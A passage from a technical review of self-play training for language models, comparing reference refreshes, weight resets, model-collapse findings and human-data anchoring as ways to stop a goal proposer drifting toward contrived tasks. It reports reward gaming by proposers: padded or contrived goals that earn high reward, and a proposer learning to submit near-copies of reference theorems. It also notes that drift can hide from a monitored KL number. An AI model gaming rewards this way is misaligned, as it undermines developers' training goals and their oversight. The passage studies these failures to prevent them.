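Each further round adds another r(g) / β to the exponent, so n rounds produce the same proposer as a single round with a penalty of β / n. For example, if training reaches its optimum before each refresh, ten refreshes at β = 1 produce the same proposer as one round at β = 0.1.

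| Rounds at β = 1 | Ordinary | Hard but sensible | Contrived | KL from the current reference | KL from the pretrained prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 17% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 31% | 68% | 1.9% | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2% | 91% | 7% | 0.006 | 2.2 |
| 23 | under 0.001% | 50% | 50% | 0.005 | 3.9 |

(The KL from the current reference is the value just before each refresh.)

Training code normally logs the divergence from the current reference, which never exceeds 0.05 nats here. Someone watching only that number would think the proposer was still close to the pretrained model, even after half its goals had become contrived. A designer who refreshes the reference should therefore keep a copy of the pretrained model and measure the divergence from that too.

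Once the solver becomes equally good at every kind of goal, a fixed reference pulls the proposer back towards the prior. Refreshes also remove this pull. After ten refreshes, the proposer would stay at 2%, 91% and 7%, because those shares are now the reference.

### Why researchers refresh the reference

The best-known refreshes come from work on solvers. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Their KL coefficient was only 0.0001, but they observed that the KL term could still dominate the loss and leave the model barely learning. From time to time they replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and restarted the optimiser, clearing the running statistics it uses to turn gradients into weight changes.

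They refreshed the reference when validation scores fell or levelled off, rather than on a fixed schedule. When they extended the first of their eight training runs, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. They refreshed the reference and continued with the same settings, and validation scores improved again. By the end, the model had gained 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles, though part of the puzzle gain came from learning to put answers in the requested tags. They also added data and changed the reward during training, so these gains can't be credited to the refreshes alone. Each refresh also came with a new optimiser, so the Codeforces recovery doesn't show whether the new reference or the new optimiser helped.

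Refreshing the reference can also preserve a fault. During the third run, the model started repeating its answers and failing to stop, so the researchers penalised responses that didn't end properly. If they had only refreshed the reference, the penalty for moving away from it would have held the model close to its repetitive state.

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) refreshed the reference model on a schedule. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, until its validation score began to fall, then returned to the best checkpoint and used it as the reference. *ARMOR* then adds one correct answer from the reference model to each group of the current model's answers, so that training keeps reinforcing solutions the model might otherwise lose. It also adjusts the update rule to account for the answers coming from two models.

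Runs that refreshed the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps all peaked higher than a run that never refreshed it, though that run also beat DAPO. Over 200 further steps, ARMOR raised the model's average mathematics score from 40.6 to 45.8. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the average rose from 45.6 to 54.3. The refreshes account for only part of these gains, and the researchers set the refresh schedule by hand.

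They also tried an ordinary KL penalty towards the original base model, but performance deteriorated rapidly. It makes sense for a solver to move away from its base model, which is worse at mathematics. A proposer's base model may be worse at setting hard problems, but it is the main record of what human-like goals look like.

Both projects trained solvers on tasks with checkable rewards. They improved accuracy, but they provide no evidence about whether a proposer's goals would stay human-like.

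ARMOR's extra answer suggests another kind of anchor, which would put a goal from the pretrained proposer into every group. The method would need to select pretrained goals that still earn a good reward, which leaves out most of the ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues found that the extra answers had to be correct, because wrong ones drove the model away from the reference. Most of a pretrained proposer's goals would earn low rewards, as wrong answers do, once the solver had mastered them. If the other goals in a group earn 0.8 and "tidy up the counter" earns 0.2, the update makes tidying less likely.

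Some researchers refresh the reference because they want the model to drift. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, taught models that reason in English to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean or Thai. A KL penalty slowed the switch to the new language, so they replaced the reference with the current model whenever the KL loss passed 0.2.

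That rule suits a change of language but would work poorly for a goal proposer. In the three-goal example with a negligible penalty, a trigger at 0.2 nats would move the reference at λ ≈ 2.5, 4.6, 7.5, 15 and 22. By the fifth move, about 44% of proposals would be contrived.

### Early experiments with weight resets

Weight resets have a longer history as a remedy for language drift, the problem that Lee, Cho and Kiela demonstrated with their French–English–German translators. Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, keeps two versions of a model. One trains on the reward, and the other is a moving average of the first one's weights, so it changes more slowly. At regular intervals, the method does two things:

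1. It replaces the trained model's weights with the average.
2. It sets the average back to the initial model.

Training therefore resumes from partway back, and the model recovers its reward quickly. In the same number of training steps, it reached higher reward and drifted less. The tests covered a small translation task through an intermediate language, a larger task that rewarded positive sentiment in film reviews, and a technical question-answering chatbot built on LLaMA-7B. The method outperformed every baseline in the film-review task.

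Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, had earlier used imitation instead of averaging. Their method starts from a pretrained "student" and repeats these steps:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher and its partner to succeed at the task.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many inputs.
4. Train the student briefly to imitate those messages.
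5. Let the student's partner adapt to the student's new messages.

The method then discards the teacher, so the only changes that last are those the student learns during a short period of imitation. A student with little time should learn regular patterns more easily than its teacher's odd habits. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's.

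They first tested this on a toy game in which one network describes an object with five properties and another reconstructs it. The method scored higher than the alternatives both at reconstructing objects and at keeping the original meanings of the words. They then repeated Lee and colleagues' translation task with 4,000 steps of task training and 200 of imitation per round. These are the resulting BLEU scores:

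| Method | German | Intermediate English |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| First translator frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| Task training alone | 27.1 | 14.5 |
| Task training plus practice on human translations | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| Seeded Iterated Learning | 28.3 | 29.4 |

Seeded Iterated Learning had the best German score and kept the English score at its starting level. Training on human translations throughout did nearly as well, and slightly better on a test of whether the English still matched the right photograph.

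The protection lasted only while the procedure continued. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went back to ordinary task training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising. The task still rewarded private codes, so the model began to develop them again.

One odd habit also survived the imitation. For a photograph of two women looking out over houses, the model wrote "two women looking at many houses in the data". "Data" and "datad" appear in several other samples where the model lacked the right word. A proposer might keep a contrived template in the same way, since it is regular and easy to imitate.

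In Seeded Iterated Learning, each student continues from the previous one, so the method isn't a full reset. Lu and colleagues found that the task score leveled off quickly when they returned to the pretrained model each time. This is the most direct evidence that a full reset limits task performance, although it comes from small translation models.

### Restarting only the proposer

No published system seems to restart its proposer from the base model every round while its solver keeps learning. The closest is *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026), whose proposer, Alice, goes through seven rounds. After each round, Alice's fine-tuning restarts from the original base model, using the new examples and those retained from all earlier rounds. The stated aims are to stop bias from accumulating and to keep difficulty estimates stable.

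The solver, Bob, trains only once, after the seventh round, so the experiment doesn't test a fresh proposer against an improving solver. Restarting from fresh weights also removes only what the repeated updates added. The training examples remain, along with the effects of choosing which ones to keep. If Alice's early examples were contrived, every later version of Alice would learn from them.

Other systems keep training the same proposer from one round to the next. *Learning What to Practice* does this with its challenger, and Huang and colleagues do it in G-Zero. G-Zero also refreshes a reference at the start of every round, but that reference belongs to the model that answers the questions.

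Absolute Zero and OpenSIR use one set of weights as both proposer and solver, so resetting the weights would also erase what the solver had learned. Resetting only the proposer requires a second copy of the model.

### Choosing when to reset

A short interval between resets keeps contrived goals rare but spends much of the training on goals that are too easy. In the three-goal example, suppose λ rises steadily from zero and a full weight reset occurs at a chosen value. These are the average shares over a whole cycle, with the rewards fixed:

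| Reset at | Ordinary | Hard but sensible | Contrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 5 | 64% | 35% | 0.7% |
| λ = 10 | 38% | 60% | 2.4% |
| λ = 20 | 19% | 70% | 10% |

Lengthening the interval from 10 to 20 steps raises the share of hard goals by ten percentage points and quadruples the share of contrived ones. The best interval depends on how much harm a contrived goal does, which the reward doesn't measure. A designer would have to choose the interval by trial and error.

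A designer could instead reset the proposer whenever a measurement shows too much drift. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) does this for networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to their inputs, resetting the weights to their running average. Resetting to an average works only if the drift has no persistent direction, since otherwise the average drifts too.

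A proposer probably drifts in a persistent direction. As long as contrived goals earn the most reward, each update tends to make them more likely, and a model that uses a running average of the weights would also come to propose them, only later. Elastic Reset partly avoids this because it restarts its average from the initial model.

Measurement is also difficult because KL from the pretrained model includes the shift to hard goals that designers want. KL reaches 2.2 nats at λ = 10, mostly because of that shift, and 3.3 at λ = 20. A threshold between those values would work in this example, but only because we already know which goals are contrived. In a real system, people would need to rate samples of the goals to set the threshold.

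### What a reset discards

A full reset removes the drift, but it also removes whatever the proposer had learned about the solver's weaknesses, and possibly its ability to follow the output format. If the proposer learned the format in an initial round of supervised training, as Yu and colleagues' proposer did, a designer could preserve that ability by resetting to the weights saved just after that round.

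The proposer would also start repeating itself, because its most probable goals are the same after every reset. R-Zero's repetition penalty wouldn't catch goals repeated from before a reset because, as Li and colleagues noted, it covers only the current batch. An archive of past goals stored outside the weights would survive the reset and could steer the new proposer away from them.

*Search Self-play* (2025) resets its stored questions rather than its proposer. The proposer writes questions for a search agent, and a buffer stores the valid ones for reuse in training. Reusing them indefinitely raised the average score from 42.4 to 44.4, and clearing the buffer periodically worked best. This "periodic reset" gives the search agent fresh questions, but the proposer's weights keep drifting.

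### A fresh proposer and a stronger solver

A weight reset changes the proposer but not the reward or the solver. By then, the solver may have mastered most of what a pretrained proposer writes. Suppose it now reaches the ordinary goals every time, the hard ones nine times in ten, and the contrived ones, which depend on luck, still half the time. The rewards for the three kinds of goal become 0, 0.2 and 1.0.

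| | Ordinary | Hard but sensible | Contrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle, at λ = 10 | 2% | 91% | 7% |
| After the reset, at λ = 10 | 4% | 3% | 93% |

In the first cycle, contrived goals didn't make up half of the proposals until λ = 23. After the reset, they reach half at λ ≈ 7 because sensible goals now receive so little reward. A reset interval that worked well at the start of training would therefore be far too long later.

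This assumes that the prior contains no sensible goals of the right difficulty for the stronger solver. But some sensible goals that were once impossible may now be within its reach. If such goals made up 0.1% of the prior and the solver reached them half the time, they would grow exactly as fast as the contrived ones. There are probably many such goals in mathematics, but there might not be many in a kitchen.

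A reset proposer can return to contrived goals even if its weights retain no trace of earlier training. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable challenger has several dominant strategies that teach the solver nothing useful, at least one of which also applies to Absolute Zero. These strategies follow from the rules of the game, so a challenger that starts afresh under the same rules has the same incentive to find them. The paper recommends limiting self-play and grounding the tasks strongly. Resetting limits how long each proposer has to find a bad strategy, and a pretrained proposer may need many samples to come across a rare one, but resetting doesn't make the strategy less rewarding.

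### Going part of the way back

A designer can also average the trained proposer's weights with the pretrained ones. This keeps some of what the proposer learned and needs no further training.

The effect is easiest to work out by mixing probabilities. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) shows that a model trained to the penalised optimum for one β can be converted into the optimum for another. The method raises the ratio of trained to reference probability to a power w, multiplies by the reference probability and rescales, which gives the optimum for β / w.

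With w = 0.5, the proposer trained at β = 0.1 becomes the one that training at β = 0.2 would produce. The share of hard goals falls from 91% to 68% and the share of contrived goals from 7% to 1.9%, while the share of the remaining goals rises from 2% to 31%. So mixing removes nearly three quarters of the contrived goals, but also about a quarter of the hard ones. A real language model has to do the mixing one token at a time, which only approximates the result for whole goals.

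If a proposer were a table that stored a log score for each goal, averaging its weights equally with the pretrained ones would have this effect, because it would halve λ. A neural network's outputs don't depend on its weights so simply, so the benefit has to be tested. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested averaging on models trained on human preferences, which lost some of their translation and reading ability as their reward rose. Averaging their weights with those of the earlier model lowered the reward, but gave a better tradeoff between reward and lost ability than nearly every other method compared. The experiments measured forgotten abilities, so it is an open question whether averaging would restore a proposer's lost goals.

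Repeated averaging also limits drift in the table. Suppose each round adds 5 to λ and averaging then halves it. The peaks are 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, always below 10. With a refresh after each round instead, λ grows without limit, through 5, 10, 15, 20 and so on. The limit under averaging depends on how far back each reset goes. If each reset moved λ only a tenth of the way back, the peaks would approach 50, where more than 99% of the proposals are contrived.

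## What model-collapse research implies, and what human data adds

KL penalties, frozen weights and resets are all meant to preserve what a model learned from human text before reward training. Another option is to keep supplying human data while the proposer trains. A common argument for this comes from research on model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones.

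Much of the research on model collapse covers models trained to copy samples of earlier output, where rare content disappears by chance. In most of the loops described so far, the reward largely determines which goals disappear. Human data can help in both cases, but the effect of a reward is much harder to offset than random loss.

### How copying loses rare goals

Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 goals, and developers train the next proposer to reproduce exactly the proportions in that sample. A goal with a probability of 0.001 appears once on average, but there is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that it doesn't appear at all. If it doesn't, the next proposer gives it a probability of zero, and no later proposer can write it. A goal that survives one round can still be lost in a later one, and after ten rounds about 84% of goals that started at 0.001 are gone. Real losses should be slower,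 because a real language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero and can relearn a goal from similar ones.

The spread of a distribution shrinks too. Suppose a model is a bell curve, and each generation fits a new curve to 100 samples from the last one by maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. This method measures spread around the samples' own mean, which is slightly closer to them than the true mean is, so the new variance is on average only 99/100 of the old one. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the original. A typical run keeps only about 13%, and the average is higher because a few runs keep much more.

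A standard correction removes this bias, so the variance stays the same on average. But a theorem in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that even with the correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the generations continue. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter more than the average, because a developer normally trains one sequence of models and has to use the result.

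### The original experiment

The usual starting point on model collapse is Shumailov and colleagues' *Nature* paper, which distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety. The paper attributes collapse to sampling error, models that can't represent the data exactly, and training methods that don't find the best fit.

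The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then read each 64-token block of the training text and wrote the next 64 tokens, which produced a synthetic dataset of the same size. They trained another model on that dataset and repeated the process. The later models did worse on real articles. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about architecture, but by the fifth generation the text was about something translated into more than 100 languages.

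When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Those runs also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained data may not be the only reason for the smaller drop. The models also wrote their text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so probably reduced variety faster than random sampling would have.

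Later models produced more text that was likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. A proposer could change in the same way, so the average log-probability of its proposals under the frozen model might look normal even if a few had become very strange.

But sampling error doesn't favour strange goals. Shumailov and colleagues point out that, under exact copying, the chance that a given outcome eventually replaces all the others equals its starting probability. If each of the three kinds of goal in the earlier example were a single goal, the contrived one would replace the others in one run out of 1,000, and the ordinary one in 900. Under the learnability reward in that example, the contrived one replaces the others every time if training continues long enough.

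### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most earlier experiments threw away the old data after each generation. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Error on the original kind of story rose from one generation to the next when each new model learned only from the previous model's stories, but stayed level or fell when it learned from all the stories so far, including the originals.

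They also worked out the error for a chain of linear regressions, each fitted to data from earlier ones. If c is the error of the first model, then after n generations:

With replacement: error = c × n
With accumulation: error = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c × π²/6

After 100 generations, the error is 100c if each generation's data replace the earlier data, and about 1.6c if the data accumulate. With accumulation, the data from generation i make up only 1/i of the total when they are added, and the error their noise adds is proportional to the square of that share, so each generation adds less error than the one before.

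Having more data isn't enough to prevent collapse. When the researchers made the synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one but still discarded the original data, the language models got worse, though more slowly.

But a limit on average error doesn't guarantee variety. In an experiment with images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details like glasses. If a table of goals keeps its 1,000 original entries, none of them can disappear. But if nine more rounds each add 1,000 new goals, a goal that appeared once in the original data could fall to 1 in 10,000.

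### What researchers mean by collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. These include average error growing without limit, average error rising at all, variety shrinking, rare cases disappearing, and models producing things unlike any real data.

These differences can lead researchers to opposite conclusions about the same result. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted the increase as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the levelling off was evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Even Shumailov and colleagues' language-model experiment is ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues note that, in an earlier version of that paper, the error measure settled at 12.5–50% above its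 starting value instead of growing without limit.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect that future models trained on web data will avoid runaway error, because real data will remain available alongside synthetic data. But they also expect such models to lose some rare content, and say that it is unclear how much or how quickly. (Some of them had also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the two papers aren't independent.)

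A self-training loop can easily replace earlier data with new data, by fine-tuning each goal proposer only on goals from the latest round. Some model-collapse researchers consider this kind of replacement unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model, but that reassurance applies less well to goal proposers.

They also stress how long complete collapse can take. If a proposer has two equally common goals and each round copies 1,000 samples, losing one of them takes about 1,400 rounds on average. Self-play experiments usually stop well before that. Pu and colleagues, for example, trained for at most 700 steps. Rare goals can disappear much sooner, and over a third of those in the earlier example were lost in a single round.

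*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that the field still has no general definition of model collapse, and cites findings that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives more precise conditions for collapse in networks of models that learn from one another. It finds that, in a wide range of cases, a model collapses only if one with no stable source of data can influence it, directly or through other models. A model can learn entirely from synthetic data and avoid collapse if the model that generated the data learned only from stable sources. By analogy, a proposer should be safer learning from the output of a model with a stable source of data than from its own output.

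### When a reward selects the training data

So far, every sample has had the same chance of entering the next training set. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when someone chooses the better ones. Its motivating example is image generators, which often show a user four pictures and let the user keep one.

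In their model, the generator writes K candidates, and a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. The next generator trains only on the picks. If K is very large, a single round changes the probabilities like this:

new probability of g = old probability of g × exp(r(g)) / Z

This is the reweighting formula from earlier, with λ rising by 1 each round. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of this procedure give the same distribution as reward training with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. In the three-goal example, ten rounds would produce 2% ordinary, 91% hard and 7% contrived goals, even though the developers never used a reward to update the weights directly. With a small K the change is slower, because no goal can become more than K times as common in one round.

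Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r), until all remaining output earns the highest reward. As in the earlier analysis, sensible goals remain in the long run only if they also earn the highest reward.

Fresh human data limits this process. Suppose a fraction h of each training set comes from people and the rest from the selected goals. A goal's share of proposals then can't fall below h times its share of the human data. If h is 10%, a goal that makes up 1% of human goals will always make up at least 0.1% of proposals.

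Contrived goals can still become common under this guarantee. The next table gives the long-run result for the three-goal example, assuming the human data have the same proportions as the prior, the rewards never change and K is very large.

| Human share of training data | Ordinary | Hard but sensible | Contrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 16% | 5% | 78% |
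| 20% | 33% | 11% | 56% |
| 40% | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 50% | 78% | 21% | 0.8% |

A small share of human data preserves the ordinary goals but leaves contrived ones in the majority. Keeping contrived goals below 1% requires about equal amounts of human and selected data. At that ratio, more than three quarters of the proposals are ordinary goals that the solver already reaches nine times out of ten. A developer could still benefit from stopping early, because with 10% human data, the proposer's goals after ten rounds are 22% ordinary, 73% hard and 5% contrived.

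*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds a similar problem with images. Adding real pictures brought the output closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount did not protect the generator from deliberately harmful selection. A goal reward can also keep favouring the same unwanted outputs, even though it isn't an adversary.

### Which proposers this research describes

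These results apply to proposers that learn by imitating their own filtered goals. The closest example so far is Alice, a proposer that developers retrained each round on all its retained examples. Keeping old examples should reduce the sampling losses, but filtering could still change which kinds of goal dominate. The students in Seeded Iterated Learning imitate samples from a reward-trained teacher, so both sampling error and reward can affect them.

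The comparison with model collapse is weaker for proposers trained by policy gradient, such as those in R-Zero and Absolute Zero. If every goal in a group earns the same reward, subtracting the group's average leaves zero, so the reward doesn't change the weights. A proposer trained to copy that group would still lose any goal that was missing from it by chance. Policy-gradient training has some sampling noise, especially when success rates are estimated from eight attempts, but its drift comes mainly from differences in reward between goals.

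The remedies differ too. A larger sample makes copying more accurate, but in reward training it can make drift easier, because the proposer is more likely to produce rare goals that score well. In the three-goal example, enlarging the first group from eight proposals to 1,000 raises the chance that it includes a contrived goal from under 1% to 63%. Storing old goals has no effect unless developers also put them into the prompt, the reward or a separate training step, because the updates use only the proposer's latest goals.

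The solver's training can resemble the collapse experiments more closely than the proposer's does. R-Zero's solver learns from the majority vote among its own answers, so its mistakes can become training data. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *SPICE* that the accuracy of these majority answers dropped from 79% to 63% as R-Zero's training continued.

Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage of new tasks they observed to a different cause, the limited range of difficulty that suits the solver. Their filtered solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while new tasks kept arriving, then more slowly until step 440 by practising on old ones, and then stopped improving. Given that limited range, they recommend bringing in outside tasks. Four other projects have tried outside material, but none had people judge whether the proposed tasks seemed human-like.

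### Human examples in the prompt

R-Few is the method that Yu and colleagues built to fix R-Zero's drift. Its human data come from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. One version of R-Few uses a random 1% of these and another uses 5%, or about 2,300 and 11,600 items. A round goes like this:

1. The proposer's prompt includes between zero and five human questions, chosen at random. With none, it has to invent a question without examples, as in R-Zero.
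2. The proposer writes new questions and earns R-Zero's reward for them, including the repetition penalty.
3. The solver attempts both the new questions and the human ones. The system keeps questions of middling difficulty, with a target range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the success rate.
4. The solver trains on that mixture, with extra weight on the human questions.

Human data therefore affect the proposer through its prompt and, indirectly, through the solver. Yu and colleagues also describe a term that would reward questions for resembling the human ones, but neither their reward formula nor their algorithm includes it.

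These are the average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on the full collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the 8B model, R-Few did slightly better than a system that used 20 times as much human data, but with the 4B model it remained 3.6 points behind that system. Yu and colleagues think larger models make better use of human examples, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

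R-Few's questions also became harder, but their length and variety stayed stable, unlike R-Zero's. The contrast suggests that human examples can keep a proposer from padding its questions while still letting it make them harder. However, R-Few's proposer trained for only 50 steps. Over a longer run, it might learn to ignore the examples, since its reward doesn't depend on following them.

Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the 5% system, using the 8B model:

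| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Few | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Without training the proposer by reward | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| Without the proposer's initial supervised training | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| Without selecting questions by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |

The paper's text and table give different results for the most important of these tests. According to the text, leaving the proposer untrained lowered scores by 1.9 points in mathematics and 1.0 in general reasoning, but the table shows drops of 3.0 and 1.5. The text's figures match the table's row for removing the initial supervised training, so Yu and colleagues may have copied them from the wrong row.

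By the table's figures, R-Few with an untrained proposer averages about 54.4 over all nine benchmarks. It scores slightly higher than R-Zero with a trained proposer and gets about two thirds of R-Few's improvement over the base model with a trained proposer. If the result holds up, a developer could skip the proposer's reward training, the main source of directed drift, and still get most of the benefit.

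These tests don't show which use of the human data matters most, because no version removes the examples from only the prompt or only the solver's training. The solver could have gained its extra points just by practising on good questions. The questions' greater stability is better evidence that the prompt helps, but R-Few's proposer also had a short round of supervised training, which may have contributed.

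People can also steer the system by choosing which examples to supply. When Yu and colleagues drew the human data from a single subject, the solver tended to improve most in that subject, though mathematics questions helped across many subjects. The choice of examples would probably matter just as much for a household robot, and examples of wasteful goals could lead it to propose more wasteful goals.

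### Hard problems as distant targets

In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) give the proposer human-written problems that the solver can't yet solve. They started with 601 programming problems from contest sites and kept the 146 that their models failed in all 100 attempts, even after several kinds of training.

The proposer sees one of these problems and writes an easier version, which the system accepts if the solver succeeds between 30% and 70% of the time. The proposer then makes that version harder without seeing the original problem, and the system accepts the result if the solver succeeds between 10% and 50% of the time. The system rejects any question too similar to an earlier one, and the solver trains on the accepted questions from both steps.

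In one original problem, the task is to find how far someone in iron armour can move around a grid full of magnets. In the proposer's easier version, it is to find the largest connected open area in a maze. The proposer's harder version adds diagonal connections and "complex patterns of walls". The easier version is a natural simplification that keeps the central idea, but the harder one is vague and mostly adds conditions.

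Jana and colleagues acknowledge that their proposer often made problems harder by adding constraints, and that it borrowed details from the original story instead of isolating the underlying idea. It did this even though it started from a human problem. Starting from a human problem also didn't always preserve variety, since some runs lost it when the researchers removed the similarity check.

The solver did improve on newer programming problems. Its chance of writing at least one correct program in 20 attempts rose from 29.7% before training to 33.7% with GASP and to 31.2% with Absolute Zero. Ordinary reward training on all 601 human problems reached 33.1%. The researchers used the same problems to choose the best version from each of their runs and to report results, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

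GASP also solved 11 of the 146 hard problems at least once across three runs, although it often solved a problem at one point in training and failed it at the next. Absolute Zero solved none, but the researchers had already removed every problem its trained model could solve. Training directly on the hard problems also solved none, which is better evidence that the intermediate questions helped.

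### Documents and outside models

SPICE uses human writing but doesn't need human-written questions. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The solver must answer without seeing the passage. Each document gives the proposer a new topic and an answer it didn't have to make up.

Liu and colleagues measured an average score of 44.9 for Qwen3-4B-Base trained with SPICE and 39.5 with R-Zero, compared with 35.8 before training. In a separate comparison, SPICE reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. The benchmarks differ from those in the R-Few table, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

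The choice of reward still mattered when the documents were available. When Liu and colleagues kept the documents but replaced SPICE's reward, the score fell from 44.9 to 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward and to 43.6 with R-Zero's. The results also suggest that rewarding tasks with a middling success rate can train a solver better than giving harder tasks higher rewards.

Two questions generated from the same passage about eclipses show how the proposer changed. The question from step 50 was about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. The one from step 480 was about an alien civilisation whose moon exactly covers its star, and the task was to find the distance to the star. Solving it requires understanding that objects look the same size when their diameters and distances are in proportion. The aliens are slightly odd, but a teacher might well use them. Using the passage kept the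 questions on a subject that people write about, but it didn't guarantee that anyone would care about them.

Outside input can also come from another model. Liu and colleagues tried a fixed 32-billion-parameter model as the proposer. It did better than R-Zero with two of the four solvers they tested and worse with the other two, while SPICE did better than the fixed proposer with all four. A stronger proposer therefore doesn't guarantee better practice tasks, perhaps because a fixed one can't adapt to the solver.

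Shi and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter model review each stage of the loop and add advice to later prompts. With R-Zero's 4B model, this lowered the average success rate of attacks designed to get harmful answers from 16.0% to 10.0%. A fixed set of written instructions lowered it only to 14.1%, so the changing feedback seems to have helped. These tests measure the safety of answers. The reviewing model's tendencies could shape the tasks over time.

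### Human problems in the reward

The coding version of *CompassPlay* uses human examples only to score the proposer and does not include them in the prompt. The examples are 32 mathematics problems with correct solutions, although the proposer writes Python tasks.

The method compares gradients. A gradient lists how the solver's error would change with a small change to each of its weights. For each proposed task, the system calculates the gradient of the solver's error on a verified solution. It then calculates the average gradient for the 32 reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine similarity of the two:

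reward = cos(gradient for the proposed task, gradient for the reference problems)

A positive reward means that a small update that improves the solver on the proposed task should also reduce its error on the reference problems. A difficult task can therefore receive little reward if the skill it teaches is unrelated to those problems. The system recalculates the reference gradient as the solver learns, so the reward for the same task can rise or fall over time.

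Averaged over the last quarter of training, the solver scored 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% under Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. The mathematics results varied considerably between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Calculating gradients takes extra time. After 69 GPU-hours of training with each reward, the lead was only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

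Hiding the reference problems from the proposer in the coding version also removes an easy way to cheat. In the Lean experiments described earlier, the proposer could see its reference theorem and learned to submit near-copies. Even with the problems hidden, the coding reward still depends only on how a task would change the solver's weights, so a very contrived program could earn a high reward if practising on it helped with the 32 problems.
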